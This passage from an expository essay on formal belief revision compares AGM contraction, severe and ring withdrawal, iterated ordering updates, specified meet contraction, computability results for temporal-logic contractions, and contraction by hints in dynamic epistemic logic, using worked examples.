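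Rott and Pagnucco also list Meyer, Labuschagne and Heidema's systematic withdrawal, which makes the opposite compromise. The agent adds the nearest worlds where p is false and all worlds strictly nearer than those. If the scholar is equally sure of both beliefs, she can give up one and keep the other. But if she is less sure about the car, she also loses that belief when she gives up the one about Shakespeare.

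### Helen's three outcomes

Suppose Helen's ordering puts "a son and a daughter" at distance 0, "only a daughter" at 1, and both "only a son" and "no children" at 2. She gives up "Cleopatra had a child" and later adds it again.

| Operation | Possibilities after she gives up "child" | What she keeps | What she believes after adding "child" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGM contraction | Both, or no children | Cn(p↔q) | Cleopatra had a son and a daughter |
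| Ring withdrawal | Both, only a son, or no children | Cn(q→p) | Cleopatra had a son |
| Severe withdrawal | All four | Cn(∅) | Cleopatra had a child |

Severe withdrawal gives the right answer here. Ring withdrawal restores only one of the two lost beliefs, but for a reason that is hard to accept. Helen adds "only a son" because it is as plausible as "no children", and she leaves out "only a daughter" because she finds it more plausible. If she had found it less plausible, at distance 2, she would have added it and would not have concluded that Cleopatra had a son. Ring withdrawal can rule out a possibility for being too plausible because it follows the principle of indifference but abandons strict preference.

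Ring withdrawal also fails in the George example. Suppose, as Spohn does, that Ivan finds it easier to believe that George is a lesser criminal than that he is innocent, so that no other world is at the same distance as the one where George is innocent. When Ivan gives up "George is a criminal", he adds only the world where George is innocent, as an AGM agent would. If he then learns that George is a shoplifter, he again has to conclude that George is a mass murderer. Severe withdrawal avoids this because it also adds the world where George is a lesser criminal. In general, ring withdrawal violates recovery only if some world where the abandoned sentence is true is exactly as close as the nearest worlds where it is false.

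But severe withdrawal succeeds partly because of the orderings in these examples. If Helen had put "no children" at distance 1 and the two single-child worlds at 2, all three operations would have left Cn(p↔q), and her belief in both children would have returned. This ordering arguably makes p↔q better established than "Cleopatra had a child", which would justify keeping p↔q if Helen had a separate reason to believe it. But she may have chosen the ordering only because she thinks childlessness was common.

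With the original ordering, severe withdrawal has a different drawback. Helen loses every belief that is no more entrenched than "Cleopatra had a child", even if it has nothing to do with Cleopatra. If her belief that her car is parked outside is one of these, she will give it up when she learns that a book about Cleopatra is a novel.

### Can an ordering be enough?

The July 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers severe withdrawal arguably the most plausible attempt to avoid recovery on belief sets. But it calls expulsiveness "highly implausible" and concludes that how to construct a plausible contraction without recovery is "still an open issue". Its discussion does not mention ring withdrawal, but including it would probably not have changed the conclusion, given how ring withdrawal treats ties and Helen's case.

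The verdict may even be too optimistic, because the scholar and Ivan can have orderings of exactly the same form:

| Distance | The scholar | Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shakespeare wrote it and the car is there | George is a mass murderer |
| 1 | Shakespeare wrote it but the car is gone | George is a lesser criminal |
| 2 | Someone else wrote it and the car is there | George is innocent |
| 3 | Someone else wrote it and the car is gone | George is innocent, and the victim of an elaborate plot |

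The scholar gives up "Shakespeare wrote it", and Ivan gives up "George is a criminal". Both sentences are true in the worlds at distances 0 and 1 and false in those at distances 2 and 3. The scholar should leave out the world at distance 1 to keep her belief about the car, but Ivan should add it so that he can later believe that George is only a shoplifter. An operation that depends only on the worlds' distances and on where the abandoned sentence is true must treat the two cases alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

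The agents differ in their reasons, which a belief base can record. If the scholar's base contains her two beliefs separately, she can remove one and keep the other. But if Ivan's base contains only "George is a mass murderer", giving up that belief also removes "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer".

Closing the contracted base under consequence gives an operation on belief sets that handles both cases and need not satisfy recovery. So a plausible operation of this kind exists if it can use a base. It remains open whether anything less than a base, but more than an ordering of worlds, would be enough.

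## Computing a contraction and updating the ordering

When an agent gives up a belief using an ordering that is separate from its belief set, AGM theory provides a new belief set but no new ordering to guide the next change. If the language can express infinitely many non-equivalent sentences, the agent may also be unable to write down or compute its new beliefs.

### Rott's rule for a new ordering

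In 1991 Rott pointed out that an AGM agent starts with beliefs and an entrenchment ordering but ends up with "a bare set of sentences". The remedy is to revise the ordering itself. The agent's beliefs come with it, since a consistent agent believes exactly the sentences above the bottom level. For an agent who learns a, Rott suggested this rule:

*In the new ordering, p ≤ q if and only if a→p ≤ a→q in the old one.*

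The conditional a→p is false only where a is true and p is false. The new entrenchment of p is therefore the distance to the nearest such world, and worlds where a is false no longer affect it.

The new ordering satisfies transitivity, dominance and conjunctiveness. If a is consistent, the sentences at the bottom are also the right ones, those the agent does not believe after an entrenchment-based revision by a. Maximality fails, because a→a is a logical truth and so a itself joins the logical truths at the top. Rott accepts a few ordinary sentences at the top, such as "penguins are birds", or F = ma for a Newtonian. But the rule puts every newly learned sentence there, and later uses of the rule never bring it down.

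Suppose Abe learns that the party does not back the subsidy (¬p). He still believes that Ms Smith will vote for it (q), and w1 and w2 no longer count. If he then learns that the party backs it after all, he has no ordering of the worlds where p is true, so he ends up with Cn(p) and no opinion about Ms Smith, although he believed q both before and after the first report. He should have returned to his original beliefs.

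Probability theory has the same problem. Conditioning on a sentence a gives it probability 1, and no later conditioning can lower that. Richard Jeffrey's solution mixes two conditional distributions, giving weight x to the one in which a is true and 1 − x to the one in which a is false. Rott concluded that belief revision similarly needs numerical degrees, such as Spohn's, instead of just an ordering.

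A better ordering is enough to fix this defect, however. Lexicographic revision, which Nayak and colleagues introduced, puts every world where the new sentence is true ahead of every world where it is false, and keeps the old order within each group. When Abe learns ¬p, his order becomes w3, w4, w1, w2. If he then learns p, the nearest world is w1, and he regains his original beliefs. Using numbers would also let us specify how firmly the agent accepts the news.

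### Reordering worlds after a contraction

Contraction needs rules of its own. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, uses such rules to describe how a small neural network changes during training. Konieczny and Pino Pérez had adapted them from Darwiche and Pearl's rules for revision. When an agent gives up p, the worlds of K÷p come first in the new ordering, and four conditions apply:

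1. Worlds where p is true keep their order among themselves.
2. Worlds where p is false keep their order among themselves.
3. If a world where p is false was more plausible than a world where p is true, it still is.
4. If a world where p is false was at least as plausible as a world where p is true, it still is.

Abe's original order is w1, w3, w2, w4. When he gives up p, he adds w3, so w1 and w3 now tie for first place, with w2 and w4 behind them. The conditions do not determine the order of w2 and w4, because p is true in w2 and false in w4. So w4 may stay below w2, tie with it or move above it.

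Moderate contraction, a proposal by Ramachandran and colleagues, settles the matter by letting w4 overtake. It puts every world where p is false ahead of every world where p is true, except for those in K÷p. Together with the first two conditions, this determines the whole ordering. The choice affects what Abe does next:

| Order after giving up p | Beliefs if he then gives up q | Beliefs if he instead learns ¬q |
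|---|---|---|
| w2 ahead of w4 | Cn(p∨q) | Cn({p, ¬q}) |
| w2 and w4 tied | Cn(∅) | Cn(¬q) |
| w4 ahead of w2 (moderate contraction) | Cn(p→q) | Cn({¬p, ¬q}) |

The last column suggests that moderate contraction goes too far. Abe has only become undecided about the party's position. Yet if he now learns that Ms Smith will not vote for the subsidy, he concludes that the party does not back it, whereas before he would have concluded that it does. A tie seems to fit mere doubt better, though it leaves him with nothing if he gives up q as well.

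Reordering also threatens one of the replies to the Cleopatra example. Helen could avoid the unwanted effect of recovery by giving up "a son", then "a daughter", then "a child", but only because her ordering stayed fixed. Under moderate contraction, giving up "a son" moves "no children" ahead of "only a son", so when she gives up "a daughter", she adds "no children" to the possibilities she allows. She no longer believes that Cleopatra had a child, so the third step changes nothing. If she then learns that Cleopatra did have a child, she will conclude that Cleopatra had a daughter, and perhaps a son too.

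Aravanis shows that an agent who always selects every remainder violates Darwiche and Pearl's rules for revision, because after each change the agent treats all the worlds outside its beliefs as tied. Suppose Carol follows this policy and at first considers only w1 possible. She learns that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy without her party's backing, and then that this was false. She should again consider only w1 possible, but she has lost her preference for it over w2 and w4, so she considers all three possible.

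### Belief sets with no finite description

Suppose the basic sentences are p and an infinite series r₁, r₂, r₃, …, where rₙ is "it will rain n days from now". An agent believes only p and its consequences, so the single sentence p axiomatizes its belief set. It gives up p by selecting only the remainder for the world where p is false and it rains every day, so it keeps p∨rₙ for every n.

No finite list of the agent's remaining beliefs implies all of these, because a finite list mentions only finitely many days. If the list doesn't mention day n, changing the rainy world so that day n is dry keeps every sentence on the list true but makes p∨rₙ false. The contraction still satisfies all eight AGM postulates if the agent ranks the rainy world nearest and the other worlds outside K as tied.

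Hansson argues that finite beings cannot hold beliefs that have no finite representation. His response is specified meet contraction. A function f assigns to each sentence p another sentence f(p), and the agent gives up p by applying full meet contraction to f(p). If f(p) is in K and is not a logical truth, then:

K÷p = K ∩ Cn(¬f(p))

If a sentence k axiomatizes K, then k∨¬f(p) axiomatizes the result, because a sentence follows from k∨¬f(p) exactly when it follows from k and ¬f(p) separately.

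Full meet contraction by p itself removes too much, but the agent can keep more by contracting by a weaker sentence f(p) instead. When Abe gives up q, AGM contraction adds only w2, the only world where p→q is false, so f(q) should be p→q. Full meet contraction by p→q then gives (p∧q)∨¬(p→q), which is equivalent to p. If f(q) is instead p↔q, which is false in both w2 and w3, the result is p∨q, as in severe withdrawal.

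The six basic postulates hold if f(p) follows from p, is not a logical truth, and stays equivalent when p is replaced by an equivalent sentence (with K left unchanged when p is a logical truth or is not in K). Abe's first choice meets these conditions, but his second violates recovery because q does not imply p↔q. Hansson proved that, under suitable conditions on f, specified meet contraction yields exactly those partial meet contractions that give a finitely axiomatized result whenever K is finitely axiomatized. Specified meet contraction cannot produce the contraction in the rain example because no sentence of that language is false in just one world.

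The agent also selects a sentence, which it can write down, whereas the usual selection function has to handle infinite remainders. But f, like γ, must be supplied in addition to the belief set K, which does not determine it.

### Contractions that no program can compute

In a finite language, a program could in principle store the result of every contraction in a table. With only five basic sentences, the table would need over four billion rows, one for each class of logically equivalent sentences. According to Almeida and Casals, exact AGM operations are co-NP-complete in the worst case, which makes them about as hard as testing whether an arbitrary sentence is a logical truth. In infinite languages, some contractions cannot be computed by any program, however long it runs.

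*Effective AGM Belief Contraction* proves this for logics that it calls compendious. They satisfy four conditions:

- The consequence operation has the three basic properties of Cn.
- The language has the classical connectives, and every belief set is the intersection of the complete consistent belief sets that include it.
- There are infinitely many non-equivalent sentences.
- Different sets of complete consistent belief sets always have different intersections.

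Linear temporal logic and several other logics for describing computer systems qualify, but classical propositional logic with infinitely many basic sentences does not, because in that logic an agent can often add or omit a world without changing its beliefs.

A compendious logic has uncountably many belief sets, but there are only countably many finite strings of symbols, so no notation can name them all. The agent has to stay within a class of belief sets that some notation does cover. The main theorem assumes that the class allows contraction, meaning that for every belief set in it, some operation satisfies the six basic postulates and never leads outside the class. It also assumes that a program can decide whether two sentences are equivalent. Then, for any K in the class:

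*K contains infinitely many non-equivalent sentences if and only if some contraction on K satisfies the six basic postulates, stays within the class and is uncomputable.*

The same holds with all eight postulates in place of six.

To see how the proof works, suppose Abe believes that it will never rain again. For every n, he believes that the first rainy day will not be day n. The disjunction of any two of these beliefs is logically true, since two different days cannot both be the first. If he has to give up the conjunction of two of them, he can give up one and keep the other, so he could rank the days in any order and always give up the belief about the higher-ranked day. There are uncountably many such orders, and each produces a different contraction. There are only countably many programs, so most of these contractions are not computable. The general proof uses a similar set of sentences,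 which exists in every K that has infinitely many non-equivalent members.

The paper's description of its result as "severe and disruptive" seems too strong. Most functions from whole numbers to whole numbers are uncomputable for the same reason, but the ones used in arithmetic are computable. Similarly, an agent needs only one contraction that it can compute and that suits its preferences.

### Automata for beliefs about time

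For linear temporal logic, such contractions exist. Its sentences describe an infinite timeline using operators for "at the next step" and "until", which can also define "always" and "eventually". Each of the usual finite notations fails to express some beliefs. A finite diagram of states and transitions can express that Mauricio swims on every second day, whatever he does on the days between, but no finite list of sentences in this logic can. No finite set of diagrams can express just that he will swim eventually. If every path through a diagram with m states leads to a swim, he must swim within m days, so the diagrams also imply a deadline.

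Büchi automata can represent both beliefs. A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if the machine can pass through marked states infinitely often. The agent believes whatever is true in every timeline that its automaton accepts.

To give up p, the agent chooses a second automaton that accepts at least one timeline, and only timelines where p is false. It then combines this with the original automaton, so that the result accepts every timeline that either accepts. *Effective AGM Belief Contraction* proves that, when an automaton represents K, this method yields exactly the contractions that satisfy the six basic postulates and produce results that automata can represent. Such a contraction is computable if and only if some program can compute a suitable second automaton for each p. The second automaton plays the same role as ¬f(p) in specified meet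 contraction, but it can also describe sets of timelines that no single sentence describes.

For the supplementary postulates, the agent needs preferences between timelines. Another kind of automaton can represent them by reading two timelines side by side and accepting the pair if the second is more plausible. The resulting contraction is computable and satisfies all eight postulates if the preference meets two conditions:

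- *Maximal cut*: for every sentence that is not a logical truth, some timeline where it is false is such that no other timeline where it is false is more plausible.
- *Mirroring*: if neither of two timelines is more plausible than the other, then any timeline more plausible than one of them is also more plausible than the other.

A contraction can be computable even if its ordering is not sensible. For example, Abe might consider a timeline more plausible the sooner it rains. If he gives up his belief that it will never rain again, he adds all the timelines where it rains today to those he considers possible. He still believes that if it does not rain today, it never will, so a single dry day would bring his old belief back.

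### Which preferences work?

A program can check mirroring, in exponential time at worst. But *Constructive Preference Relations* proves that no program can decide, for every preference automaton, whether it satisfies maximal cut.

The proof uses simple machines whose memory cannot grow during a run. For any such machine, one can build a preference automaton that ranks each configuration just below the next one. If the machine runs forever, it must repeat configurations, because its fixed memory allows only finitely many. A single sentence can then describe the configurations in the run, and none of them is most plausible. Maximal cut therefore holds exactly when the machine halts from every configuration, which no program can decide in general.

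A systematic search would eventually find any violation of maximal cut, but no search can always confirm that there is none, so no set of construction methods can produce all and only the suitable preference automata. The paper leaves open whether the problem is still undecidable for preferences already known to satisfy mirroring.

It also shows that mirroring and maximal cut together force the preference to be a ranking, in which timelines fall into levels and those on the same level tie. The result extends to every compendious logic, where the contractions that satisfy all eight postulates are exactly those that come from ranking complete consistent belief sets in a way that satisfies maximal cut. Eve's incomparable options are therefore unacceptable in these richer languages, as they were in the small one.

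Four methods of construction guarantee both conditions. An agent can:

- sort the timelines into a finite list of levels, each with its own automaton
- prefer timelines where a chosen sentence comes true sooner
- prefer timelines closer to its current beliefs, measuring the distance between two timelines by their largest difference at any one step (if the beliefs are consistent and an automaton represents them)
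- use one ranking to break the ties in another, provided that both come from these methods

### Contraction by a hint

Dynamic epistemic logic can avoid having to update an ordering by not using one. It models how announcements change the beliefs of several agents, including their beliefs about each other. In *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026), Alice believes that her office door is closed until Bob tells her that it might be open. Agents who believe p and hear that p might be false add every world in the model where p is false to those they consider possible, while agents who do not believe p add none. The result is another model of the same kind, so the next hint works in the same way.

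Belardinelli and Zhang avoid plausibility orderings partly because these make agents infallible about their own beliefs. An employer, though, may sincerely claim to regard men and women as equally qualified but believe otherwise. They also prove that the standard method of updating plausibility models cannot turn Alice's preference for "closed" over "open" into a tie. This is a limit of that method, since moderate contraction produces such ties whenever an agent gives up a belief.

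The AGM postulates fare differently once sentences can describe beliefs:

| Postulate | When it holds |
|---|---|
| Closure, extensionality | Always |
| Success | For factual sentences, and some sentences about beliefs |
| Inclusion, conjunctive overlap | For the agent's factual beliefs |
| Conjunctive inclusion | For factual beliefs, if the conjunct the agent loses is factual too |
| Vacuity | If no agent believes the sentence in any world of the model |
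| Recovery | Not in general |

Inclusion fails because, after Bob's hint, Alice believes that she does not believe the door is closed, and she did not believe this before. Success fails if Bob instead tells her that the door might be open while she believes it is closed. Alice then stops believing that it is closed. She is now certain that she does not falsely believe it is closed, so she still believes the sentence that his hint cast doubt on.

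Recovery fails in the sense that giving up a sentence and then adding it back need not restore the original model. Suppose Alice believes that Clark has no opinion about the door. After Bob's hint, a public announcement that the door is closed gives Clark an opinion, so Alice rightly does not regain her old belief about him.

This does not help critics of recovery. The hint adds only worlds where the sentence is false, so factual beliefs do return, including Helen's belief in both children. For factual beliefs, the operation is full meet contraction within the worlds of the model, so it also removes too much.
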